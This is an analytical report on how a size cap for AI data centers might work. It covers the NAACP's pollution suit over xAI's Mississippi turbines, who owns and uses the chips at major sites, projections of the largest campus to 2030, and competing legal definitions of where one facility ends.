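In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need air permits, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed and sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. The complaint, as summarized in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), concerns at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, which could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

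The stop order is a bigger threat to the company than the penalties, which would come to about $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation. Anthropic alone pays SpaceXAI about $41 million a day for computing at the two Colossus sites. When the NAACP asked for an emergency shutdown in May, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

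In June the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's model, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. A cap on a site with military users would probably face the same argument.

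SpaceXAI has agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 of the temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company expects the removal to take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). It had shut down the first 11 by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

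On October 12 xAI supported a government request for a federal appeals court to pause the NAACP's pollution case against it, and told the judges that the US military relied on Grok for targeting (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)). A week later the district court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the suit. Moltzen (2026) then reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department had filed its own claim, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's earlier advice does not bind the court. She did not order any turbine to stop. In late November her ruling was still the latest step listed on the case page of Earthjustice,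 one of the groups representing the NAACP (*Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*).

The outcome could change how much of Colossus 2 counts as operational. In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW, but the Southern Environmental Law Center has appealed the permit. At the default overhead, those generators would support about 860 MW of IT power, well below the 1,246 MW now at the site. SpaceXAI has ordered another 1.9 GW of large turbines and may yet get a grid connection. If neither is in place before the temporary turbines are removed, the site will have more computing hardware than it can run, and a cap based on installed chips would give a higher baseline than one based on usable power.

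### Stargate Abilene

Abilene grew in a more orderly way. The campus has eight buildings of equal size, each with about 127,000 H100e and an estimated cost of $3.9 billion. Land clearing for the first two began at the end of May 2024. Oracle started delivering racks of chips in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the first building was full within three months. The second building followed in December, and the other six came into use in pairs during 2026. The later buildings went up quickly. The sixth still had no chillers in March 2026, but Oracle had delivered it by September.

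Abilene also had a grid connection from the beginning. A 200 MW substation dating from 2022 could supply the first buildings while workers built a second one for 1 GW, which looked complete by July 2026. The developers added a ten-turbine gas plant as well. If both substations can run at full rating, they cover the campus's peak demand of about 1.15 GW without the turbines. An order to stop the gas plant would therefore disrupt Abilene much less than the NAACP's suit could disrupt Colossus 2.

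### Owners and tenants

A cap has to place its obligations on someone, and at most of the largest sites there are several candidates.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Other companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | – |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | Solaris (rents out turbines) |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | – |
| Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | Crusoe (builder) |
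| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | QTS and Vantage (some buildings) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | QTS (builder and landlord) |

Only Meta both owns the chips at its site and is their sole user, though some are in other companies' buildings. Anthropic uses chips at three of these six sites but owns none at any of them. In May 2026 it agreed to take all of Colossus 1's capacity, and in June it began using part of Colossus 2. Cleanview, citing SpaceX's filing, reports that Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

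Even without its share of Colossus 2, Anthropic has nearly 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) across New Carlisle and Colossus 1, more than OpenAI has at Abilene. A cap on facility size would be awkward to enforce against users like these, because a tenant can leave within three months and the chips stay in place for someone else to use.

The owner of the chips is a better choice, since it decides how many go into a site and can remove them. The owner may not control the rest of the site, though. At Abilene, Oracle could report the number of chips, but a regulator who wanted to check the power supply or enter the buildings might also need to place obligations on the campus operator.

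## Sites under construction and the likely size of the largest site by 2030

The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW of IT power there by May 2028, about 1.8 times what Colossus 2 has today. Projections for the largest site around 2030 range from slightly more than that to 15 GW or higher. A 5 GW cap would not affect any site this decade under the lowest projection, but under the highest, some site would exceed it by the summer of 2028.

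### What is under construction

The table lists the five largest projects by planned IT power, followed by five other large ones.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power, Nov. 30, 2026 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected | Planned H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 2,263 | May 2028 | 4,528,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,925 | March 2028 | 1,746,000 |
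| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 0 | 1,750 | December 2028 | 5,104,000 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 1,632 | January 2028 | 4,143,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 | February 2027 | 1,824,000 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | 0 | 1,400 | November 2028 | 3,623,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Meta (unconfirmed) | 0 | 1,133 | November 2027 | 2,251,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 1,022 | July 2028 | 1,164,000 |
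| Goodnight, Texas | Google (likely) | 0 | 1,006 | October 2027 | 2,011,000 |
| Google Fort Wayne, Indiana | Google | 0 | 863 | June 2028 | 2,941,000 |

These ten sites would have a total of 14.5 GW of IT power, of which 3.3 GW is running. If the projects finish on schedule, at least nine sites will have 1 GW or more of IT power by the end of 2028, up from two today. The baseline for a cap would therefore grow the longer the drafters wait. All ten sites are in the United States, though Stargate UAE could also be very large by 2028.

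The sites would rank quite differently by compute. New Mexico would be first and New Carlisle ninth, because the estimate for New Carlisle is based on Amazon's chips, while those for several other sites are based on Nvidia's next generation. Fort Wayne would have less than half of New Carlisle's power but about 70% more compute.

Most of the completion dates rest on permits, company statements and comparisons with earlier buildings. Microsoft was leveling the ground for nine more buildings in Wisconsin in May 2026, and Epoch AI adds two years, an average construction time. At New Carlisle, the first 16 buildings took 22 months to complete from the stage that the next 14 had reached in May. For the site in Santa Teresa, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year to the end date of the stormwater permit, the end of 2027, because no building had a finished roof in June. Epoch AI's *OpenAI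 Stargate Shackelford* takes completion dates for ten 140 MW buildings from state filings and adds six months to each for fitting out, which gives staggered opening dates from August 2027 to November 2028. Epoch AI estimates that such dates are right to within six months about 80% of the time.

Two of the sites with no capacity in the table are close to opening. In *Google Fort Wayne*, Epoch AI expected the site's first AI building to open around December 1 with 173 MW. In *QTS Cedar Rapids*, it expects three buildings with 448 MW to open by the end of the month. Those three buildings had their chillers in place in October, but the number of cars and trucks parked outside suggested that crews were still testing equipment.

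### Hyperion's 5 GW and other announced sizes

Meta describes Hyperion, its campus at Holly Ridge in northern Louisiana, as a 5 GW cluster. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists 1,632 MW, about a third of that.

If Meta means facility power, part of the difference is the unit, because 5 GW of facility power corresponds to about 4.2 GW of IT power at the default overhead for large cloud companies. The remaining gap of more than 2.5 GW arises because the tracked figure covers only the first phase, which Meta expects to open in January 2028. For this phase, the utility, Entergy, asked to build three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, and the regional grid operator planned substations for a load of 1.8 GW. In September 2026, Epoch AI wrote that it had "no concrete evidence" of 5 GW at Holly Ridge alone.

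In July, Meta raised the budget for its Louisiana site from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). How much power that would pay for depends on what the budget covers. If it covers a complete site with its chips, at a flat rate of $38 billion per GW, it would pay for 1.3 GW. If it covers only buildings, land and utilities, at $12 billion per GW, it would pay for 4.2 GW of IT power, which is what a 5 GW campus needs. Baeza Garcia calls it an infrastructure budget, which favors the larger figure, but the original $10 billion would then have covered only about half of the first phase.

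The plans for electricity are better evidence. In November, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that Entergy was preparing to ask regulators for seven more gas plants. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) puts the total at ten plants and forecasts that the project will draw about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. If the seven match the average size of the first three, the ten plants would total about 7.5 GW, well over what a 5 GW campus would need. Meta and its utility therefore seem serious about the expansion. But a regulator classifying Hyperion's capacity by stage today would count about 1.6 GW as under construction and the rest as announced.

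The two numbers differ for other reasons at other sites. Lockwood, in *AI datacenters*, gives New Carlisle as 2.2 GW. The tracked 1,925 MW of IT power implies about 2.3 GW of facility power, so the whole difference comes from counting facility power instead of IT power. The New Mexico campus is to run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. Dividing that capacity by the default overhead of 1.4 gives exactly the 1,750 MW in the table.

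Official documents can also understate a site's size. In Cedar Rapids, a shell company owned by the developer QTS requested 616 MW from the grid. That matches the first three buildings, but the full plan would need more than twice as much. The tracked figure for Fairwater Wisconsin may also be too low for 2030. Microsoft started with 315 acres, then won approval for another 1,000 and bought a 160-acre parcel. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026), Microsoft also got permission in early 2026 for 15 additional buildings. The tracked plan includes nine buildings beyond the first two, and those nine may be among the 15.

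### How earlier forecasts turned out

When Epoch AI launched its database on November 4, 2025, it predicted that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The table compares these predictions with Epoch AI's current estimates, using the default overhead for each owner.

| Site | Predicted | Reached 1 GW | Facility power, Nov. 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,240 MW |
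| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 1,740 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | not reached | 760 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not reached | 810 MW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 1,150 MW |

Two sites passed 1 GW within the period, two to four months late, and Abilene followed in November. The other two missed for different reasons. Microsoft finished all four tracked buildings in Atlanta by June, but they turned out smaller than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI had called that site "borderline" from the start. Two more shells are under construction on the campus, and it isn't clear whether Microsoft will be the tenant. At Prometheus, the buildings were ready before their power plants, and the site is now scheduled to pass 1 GW in July 2027, 14 months late.

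The same forecast was more accurate for compute. It predicted that Colossus 2 would have a capacity of 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the current estimate is 1,475,000.

Fairwater Wisconsin was predicted to open in March 2026, only a few weeks before Microsoft announced the start of operations on April 16. The date for the whole site has slipped much further, from September 2027 to May 2028, and the design has changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power from four buildings of around a gigawatt each. The current plan has two large buildings and nine smaller ones, totaling about 2.7 GW.

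Hyperion's date is still January 2028, as it was a year ago. This is weak evidence of progress, because the date comes from Meta and no part of the site has been due to open yet.

Other opening dates have slipped during 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected the first building at Shackelford to open in January 2027, but by July it had moved the date to August 2027. The first building at Goodnight slipped from June to December 2026. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* explains that even the September date in the developer's filing looked unachievable in April. None of these dates has moved earlier. It is reasonable to expect some of the 2028 completions in the first table to slip to 2029. That would make little difference to the largest site in 2030, but it would matter for a baseline in 2028.

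### Three ways to project to 2030

The simplest projection counts only existing projects. Colossus 2 would hold the power record until Hyperion passes it in January 2028. New Carlisle would take the record that March, and Fairwater Wisconsin would set the last record in this projection in May, at 2.26 GW.

This is close to a minimum for 2030. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished. The existing gigawatt campuses took 16 to 29 months from cleared land, so a site begun in 2027 or early 2028 could still be running by 2030. Hyperion's full expansion is also missing from the list. If Meta completes it by 2030, the largest site would have about 4.2 GW of IT power.

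The second method extends the ten-month doubling in the record for power. From Colossus 2's 1.25 GW at the end of November 2026, three years allow 3.6 doublings:

1.25 GW × 2^(36/10) = 1.25 GW × 12.1 = about 15 GW of IT power in late 2029

The projected size of the largest site depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates growth of 2.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7, which would give 8.5 to 25 GW after three years. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes of past records to reflect measurement error, the estimated growth rate fell as low as 1.5 times a year, which would give only 4.2 GW. The trend is based on only six records in two years, two of which New Carlisle set when it was already the largest site.

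The third projection dates from April 2025, when Pilz and colleagues extended the growth they had measured since 2019. They concluded that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. A rough reconstruction of this projection starts from Colossus 1 in March 2025 and runs five and a quarter years.

| | Colossus 1, March 2025 | Growth per year | Total growth | Result for June 2030 | Published |
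|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 1.60× | 12× | 2.4 million | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.92× | 31× | $215 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 1.95× | 33× | 10 GW | 9 GW |

The 9 GW includes cooling and other overhead, so it corresponds to about 7.5 GW of IT power. For the same date, June 2030, the ten-month trend gives about 25 GW of IT power, more than three times as much.

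One reason for the gap is that the largest site is already well above the older trend. At the growth rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the leading site would have reached about 950 MW of facility power by now, and Colossus 2 has nearly twice that. The growth rates also differ because they cover different periods. The older rate of 1.95 times a year includes years when a training cluster needed only a few megawatts, while the ten-month trend covers only the investment boom since 2024, when companies were willing to pay very high prices to build quickly.

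For 2028, the tracked projects have about half the power predicted by the trend of doubling every ten months. A line fitted to both past and projected records bends at the present, with growth slowing from 2.3 times a year to 1.5, and this bent line does better than a straight one on a standard statistical test. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence because it depends on five projected points, and says it is unclear whether growth will slow.

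Cost is a stronger reason to doubt 15 GW. At $38 billion per GW, such a site would cost about $570 billion, more than the $500 billion that Epoch AI gives for the whole Stargate program. With chips as efficient as those expected in New Mexico, it would also hold about 44 million H100e, more than twice all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025.

The largest site seems most likely to have about 4 GW of IT power at the end of 2029. Hyperion would reach that size if fully expanded, and growth of 1.5 times a year after Fairwater Wisconsin opens in full would give 4.4 GW. The 7.5 GW implied by the older study is possible by mid-2030, but only if someone starts building a site more than three times the size of Fairwater Wisconsin within the next year or two. These projections differ too much to base a cap on any one of them.

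Growth in the largest site's compute may slow less than growth in its power. In January 2028, Hyperion would have about half the power predicted by doubling today's record every ten months. Its planned 4.1 million H100e would be only about a fifth below the 5.3 million predicted by compute's seven-month doubling trend. Growth in the largest site will probably pause before then, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much ahead of Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

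### What limits the size of one site

Electricity is the tightest limit. Events in 2026 support the expectation of Pilz and colleagues that chip production and investment would keep up with their projection but power would not. They reasoned that the projected 9 GW equals the output of nine nuclear reactors, and that no existing industrial facility uses that much.

Prometheus is the clearest example of a site with finished buildings that still lack power. Epoch AI expects six of the site's tents to stay unused for almost two years after workers completed the shells, until a third gas plant is ready in July 2028.

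Developers who build their own power plants avoid the wait for the grid, but they need fuel, permits, equipment and space on or near the site. In January 2026 Crusoe applied for a 933 MW gas plant at Goodnight, according to Cleanview. That plant would not be enough by itself for the full campus, which would need at least 1,200 MW. Hawkins reports that one of the first gas plants at Hyperion is over its original budget. Colossus 2 depends on temporary turbines that SpaceXAI has agreed to remove.

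A shortage of chips or memory limits how much equipment a company can install in total, but it gives the company no reason to divide that equipment among several sites. A company with few chips and plenty of space might even prefer to put them all at its best site. The number of chips in the older projection no longer looks extreme, since Colossus 2 already has at least 440,000.

The same is mostly true of money. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing or reserves. Two months later, in a case study of Anthropic, it judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Owners can also pay for a campus one building at a time and stop if the money runs out. A 15 GW site would test owners' ability to pay, but a 4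 GW site would cost roughly $150 billion over several years, less than twice the estimate for Fairwater Wisconsin.

Local opposition, like power supply, varies by place. In Louisiana the dispute is about who pays. *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026) describes regulators examining how open Meta has been and how much risk Entergy's other customers would carry if the utility builds seven more plants for one buyer. *Giant data centers 1H26* (Uptime Institute, 2026) lists local opposition and legislation among the growing obstacles, along with power and supply chains. But it also counts 84 new proposals worldwide for data centers above 100 MW in the first half of the year, so opposition has not yet reduced the number of plans. It may well affect where developers build and how large each site is.

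Power and local opposition are therefore the two limits that push developers toward several sites. Microsoft told The Wall Street Journal (2025) that one location can supply only so much energy, and that spreading its demand lets it expand without "overburdening any individual community". OpenAI had planned to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW, but by May 2026 it had decided to put the added capacity at other locations, Epoch AI reports. Microsoft then took a 900 MW site next door, built by the same company, Crusoe. The area will have about as much capacity as OpenAI had planned, split between two tenants.

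Separate sites are a poorer substitute for one large site if they can't work together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets its two Fairwater campuses train the same model, with more sites to follow. Multi-campus clusters are still uncommon, and Epoch AI says companies have demonstrated them only below the scale of the leading systems. If Microsoft succeeds, the largest campus could stay near 2 GW while the largest training cluster keeps growing. A cap on each campus would do little to stop that growth unless the drafters counted linked campuses as one facility.

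## Where one facility ends and the next begins

In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is preparing to build two data center buildings next to the eight it has built for OpenAI. Microsoft will own the chips in the new ones. If all ten buildings count as one facility, it will hold 2.5 million H100e by the end of 2027. If the new buildings count as a separate facility, the larger of the two facilities will hold about 1.5 million. A cap of 2 million H100e per facility would forbid the campus in the first case and allow it in the second.

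A per-site limit needs a rule for which buildings to count together. The rule can depend on how far apart the buildings are, who owns or controls them, whether their computers share a network, or whether the land is continuous. Existing laws and datasets, none of which were created for a cap, combine these tests in different ways.

### Four hard cases

The table lists sites in four areas where the boundary between facilities is open to dispute. The Microsoft figures, from Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, are for the site once it is finished. The Google figures come from Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion*, *Google Council Bluffs (East)* and *Google Lincoln*.

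| Area | Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Abilene | Microsoft expansion (November 2027) | Microsoft | 672 | 1,481,000 |
| Memphis | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 340 | 276,000 |
| Memphis | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Albany | Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| New Albany | Google New Albany | Google | 333 | 324,000 |
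| Omaha | Google Omaha | Google | 237 | 199,000 |
| Omaha | Google Papillion | Google | 237 | 101,000 |
| Omaha | Google Council Bluffs (East) | Google | 237 | 339,000 |
| Omaha | Google Lincoln | Google | 141 | 198,000 |

The two campuses at Abilene share an address. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Microsoft Campus* puts the new one at 5502 Spinks Road, which is also where Epoch AI places Stargate Abilene. Converge Digest's *Crusoe Plans 900 MW Campus in Abilene to Support Microsoft Workloads* treats the two as a single Crusoe site of about 2.1 GW. The new buildings are counted as a separate campus because the customer changed, and they would have been part of Stargate Abilene if OpenAI had kept to its plan to enlarge it.

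Colossus 1 and 2 have the same owner but are further apart. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts the distance at just over 8 miles (about 13 km). It also lists a Colossus 3 in Southaven, Mississippi, a few hundred feet from Colossus 2 across a road and the state line. Epoch AI seems to count Colossus 3 as part of Colossus 2, since its entry covers several buildings with at least 440,000 chips, while Measured AI puts Colossus 2 alone at about 350,000. Cleanview lists even Colossus 1 and 2 as a single entry.

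Meta's and Google's sites face each other across Beech Road in New Albany, Ohio, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026). Google's sites around Omaha are in four cities, one of them across the Missouri River in Iowa.

The choice of rule can decide which site is the largest in the world. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis ranking from early 2026 that groups campuses joined by high-speed links. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus took the top two places, and Amazon's New Carlisle was fourth. Epoch AI, which lists Google's campuses separately, ranked New Carlisle first at the time.

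### Distance

Distance is the easiest test to check because anyone with satellite images can measure it, including a foreign government with no access to the site. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialized AI hardware, whether or not the buildings are networked. It sets no fixed limit on distance but uses less than 10 km as a rule of thumb.

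A law would have to be more exact about where to measure from. If each building only has to be within 10 km of some other building in the group, a chain of buildings could stretch much further. Measuring from a central point avoids this, but the result then depends on which point is chosen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem with oil and gas sites, and its 2016 rule treats well sites as adjacent if they share equipment and are within a quarter of a mile of each other, measured from the center of the equipment at each site.

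A 10 km limit used alone would combine Prometheus with Google New Albany, for a total of about 1.09 million H100e, and would add the Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. It would leave Colossus 1 and 2 separate, although one company owns both, because they are 13 km apart. Combining Google's sites around Omaha would require a limit of tens of kilometers. In a data center hub such as northern Virginia, a limit that large would combine sites belonging to many unrelated companies.

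### Contiguous and adjacent land

Parcels of land are contiguous if they touch, which a regulator can check in local property records. But the test is easy to defeat, because a public road or a strip of land sold to someone else is enough to split a site in two. Colossus 2's Mississippi building would count as a separate facility for the same reason.

Prometheus would probably be divided as well. According to Measured AI, the two gas plants that supply the campus's southern and northern tents are about 4.5 miles apart, in a business park with several other owners. By Epoch AI's figures, each working tent has about 29,000 H100e. Counting the six working tents in the north as a separate site would reduce Prometheus from 770,000 H100e to about 595,000.

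Laws therefore tend to add the word "adjacent", which has caused much dispute under the US Clean Air Act. Large sources of pollution need stricter permits under the act, so an owner can gain by presenting one plant as several small ones. A cap would create the same incentive. Federal permit rules count polluting activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are under common control, and stand on "contiguous or adjacent properties".

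For years the EPA judged whether two sites were "adjacent" partly by whether they worked together. In 1997 it treated a minerals plant in Utah and a pumping station 21.5 miles away as one source because a dedicated channel connected them. It later applied the same reasoning to a gas plant in Michigan and the wells that fed it, 500 feet to 8 miles away. The plant's owner sued, and in *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012) a federal appeals court held that "adjacent" refers only to physical proximity. In 2019 the EPA adopted that reading for every industry except oil and gas, which has its own rule. The EPA set no fixed distance but allowed for a small gap, such as a right of way.

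Colossus 1 and 2 are about as far apart as the gas plant and its most distant well, and Memphis is in that court's region. They would almost certainly be two sources under the current reading. The older reading suits computing better, since two buildings 8 miles apart can be used for the same training run. But it required the EPA to judge case by case how closely two operations depended on each other, and owners could not know before they built whether their sites would count as one source.

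### Ownership and control

Different companies may own a data center's land, building, chips and power plant. The main proposal in the U.S. Congress to deal with this is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. Section 3(a) counts buildings and equipment as one data center if they are on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" and the same entity, or companies under common control, own or operate them. This applies whether the site has one occupant or several.

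The common-control wording matters because owners routinely hold sites through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. SpaceXAI operates its Tennessee data centers through CTC Property LLC and holds the Mississippi building through MZX Tech LLC. Google's four campuses in central Ohio belong to Montauk Innovations, Magellan Enterprises and Table Mountain Industries. A rule based on the name on the deed would treat each company's sites as if they had several unrelated owners.

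The bill's wording on several occupants would most likely make Abilene one facility, since Crusoe is the developer of both campuses. This is arguable, though, because the bill counts server racks as part of a data center if the same entity owns or operates them, and Oracle will own the racks on one campus and Microsoft those on the other. Epoch AI's definition has a similar problem. It allows two groups of buildings to count as one site if they share a facility operator, which would seem to make Abilene one site, but Epoch's database has two entries with different chip owners.

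S. 4214 would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers generally, so whether Abilene counts as one site or two matters little under the bill. If a size cap used the same wording, the legality of Microsoft's buildings could depend on how the sites are counted.

Even the owner of the chips can be hard to identify. Measured AI reports that at Colossus, a fund raised by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners buys GPUs and leases them to xAI, but SpaceX keeps the same chips on its own balance sheet.

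A contract can also divide what looks like one operation. The Socrates South gas plant in New Albany sends its power directly to Meta's neighboring campus and has no connection to the grid. Ohio's air pollution rule still treats the plant and the campus as separate sources, because a contract keeps the plant under the control of its operator, Williams. If a cap used the same test, a company could leave part of a campus under a contractor's control and rent the computing.

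In 2018 the EPA narrowed "control" to mean the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air pollution rules. The equivalent for a cap on compute would be the power to decide how many chips go into a building. Oracle and Microsoft would have that control at Abilene, so the campus would count as two facilities. If the cap were on electric power instead, Crusoe might have control of the whole campus, which would make it one facility.

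Outsiders can't reliably check ownership. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and a user for 71, but marks some of those entries as likely or speculative. A regulator would need legal powers to verify ownership. S. 4214 would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and conduct inspections, and it calls for quarterly reports that list "all financial vehicles involved in the operation" of each data center.

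### Network connection

A test based on network connections comes closest to the purpose of a cap, because chips can share a training run only if they can exchange data. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used such a test to decide which computing clusters companies had to report. A cluster met the test only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s. Transitively means that if A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C count as connected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

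The order did not say whether a campus counts as a single data center. If it does, Stargate Abilene is one cluster of up to 1,019,000 H100e. If each building counts as its own data center, the campus has eight clusters of about 127,000 H100e each.

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. The proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). The cluster test quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* also does not require the machines to be in one place. Campuses in different states could therefore count as one cluster if their connection qualified as data center networking.

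Neither speed would exclude much today. At Colossus 1, each GPU has its own 400 Gbit/s connection. Meta's network for Prometheus uses 800 Gbit/s links, bundled to carry at least 16 million Gbit/s between a pair of regions. A useful threshold would have to be based on the total capacity between two groups of chips relative to the number of chips in each. That would separate a connection built for training from an ordinary office or internet link.

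This test is the hardest to verify from outside. Satellite images don't show buried fiber, and finding the cable would not show what it carries. Inspectors would need network plans and access to the switches. Owners can also change a network quickly. Meta emptied five ordinary data center buildings and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. An owner could declare two facilities on the baseline date and connect them the following year.

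Without a limit on distance, the test can also count sites in several states as one facility. Measured AI reports that Google can train its Gemini models across central Ohio, Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs. Those sites and New Albany have about 1.3 million H100e, including the 332,000 listed in Epoch AI's *Google Columbus*. Training across distant sites limits what any per-site rule can achieve, but expanding the definition of "facility" to cover it would turn the rule into a limit on networks.

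### The same sites under each definition

The table shows the size of the largest single facility in each area under each rule, in thousands of H100e. It counts Microsoft's Abilene buildings at their completed size. For rules that depend on network links, the table assumes that fiber connects Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, that fiber also connects the three Google sites nearest Omaha to each other, and that OpenAI's and Microsoft's networks at Abilene are separate.

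| Rule | Abilene | Memphis | New Albany | Omaha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance under 10 km, any owner | 2,500 | 1,475 | 1,094 | 339 |
| Epoch AI, as its database applies the definition | 1,481 | 1,475 | 770 | 339 |
| Epoch AI, wording taken literally | 2,500 | 1,475 | 770 | 339 |
| S. 4214, if "connected" requires nearby land | 2,500 | 1,475 | 595 | 339 |
| S. 4214, if fiber counts as a connection | 2,500 | 1,751 | 770 | 639 |
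| Executive Order 14110, one campus as one data center | 1,481 | 1,475 | 770 | 339 |
| 2024 proposed rule, without co-location | 1,481 | 1,751 | 770 | 639 |
| Clean Air Act test, current reading | 1,481 or 2,500 | 1,475 | 595 | 339 |
| Clean Air Act test, older reading | 1,481 or 2,500 | 1,751 | 770 | 639 |

Abilene's size varies most in absolute terms, depending on whether the rule groups buildings by developer or by who owns the chips. At Memphis and Omaha, the size depends on whether separate sites linked by fiber count as one facility. S. 4214 doesn't define "connected", and the choice of definition changes the size of Google's largest facility around Omaha by almost a factor of two. The New Albany total exceeds a million only if the rule ignores ownership.

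Some texts have no boundary test. President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits, in the Federal Register (2025), applies to "a facility" above a certain electrical load but does not define the word. The omission does little harm in an order meant to speed up permits, because developers want to qualify, but it would matter more under a cap, which they would want to avoid.

### Splitting, unrelated neighbors and possible repairs

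Suppose the cap were 1 million H100e. Under a narrow rule, Google would not have to change anything around Omaha. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100e and the Lincoln site 672,000 by mid-2028. Even if the other two stayed at their present size, the four would have about 2 million between them, and none would exceed the cap. Google chose this layout before anyone proposed a cap, and other companies could copy it for new sites. (Dividing an existing campus is harder.)

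A broad rule, such as one based only on distance, could count different companies' chips toward the same cap. In New Albany, Meta and Google would together exceed the cap, though each is below it alone, and someone would have to decide which of them must remove chips. If the later arrival always had to do so, a company could use up an area's allowance and keep its rivals out. At Abilene, Oracle's chips alone already exceed 1 million H100e, which would leave Microsoft no room.

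The regulator could avoid much of this problem by adding up all the chips that one ultimate owner has in an area. SpaceXAI would then have 1.75 million H100e in Memphis, and Meta and Google would be counted separately. Without a boundary on the area, the rule would cap a company's total computing. A metropolitan area is one option, because official boundaries already exist and a company can't redraw them. A company could still build just outside the boundary, but that would be harder than moving a site's fence.

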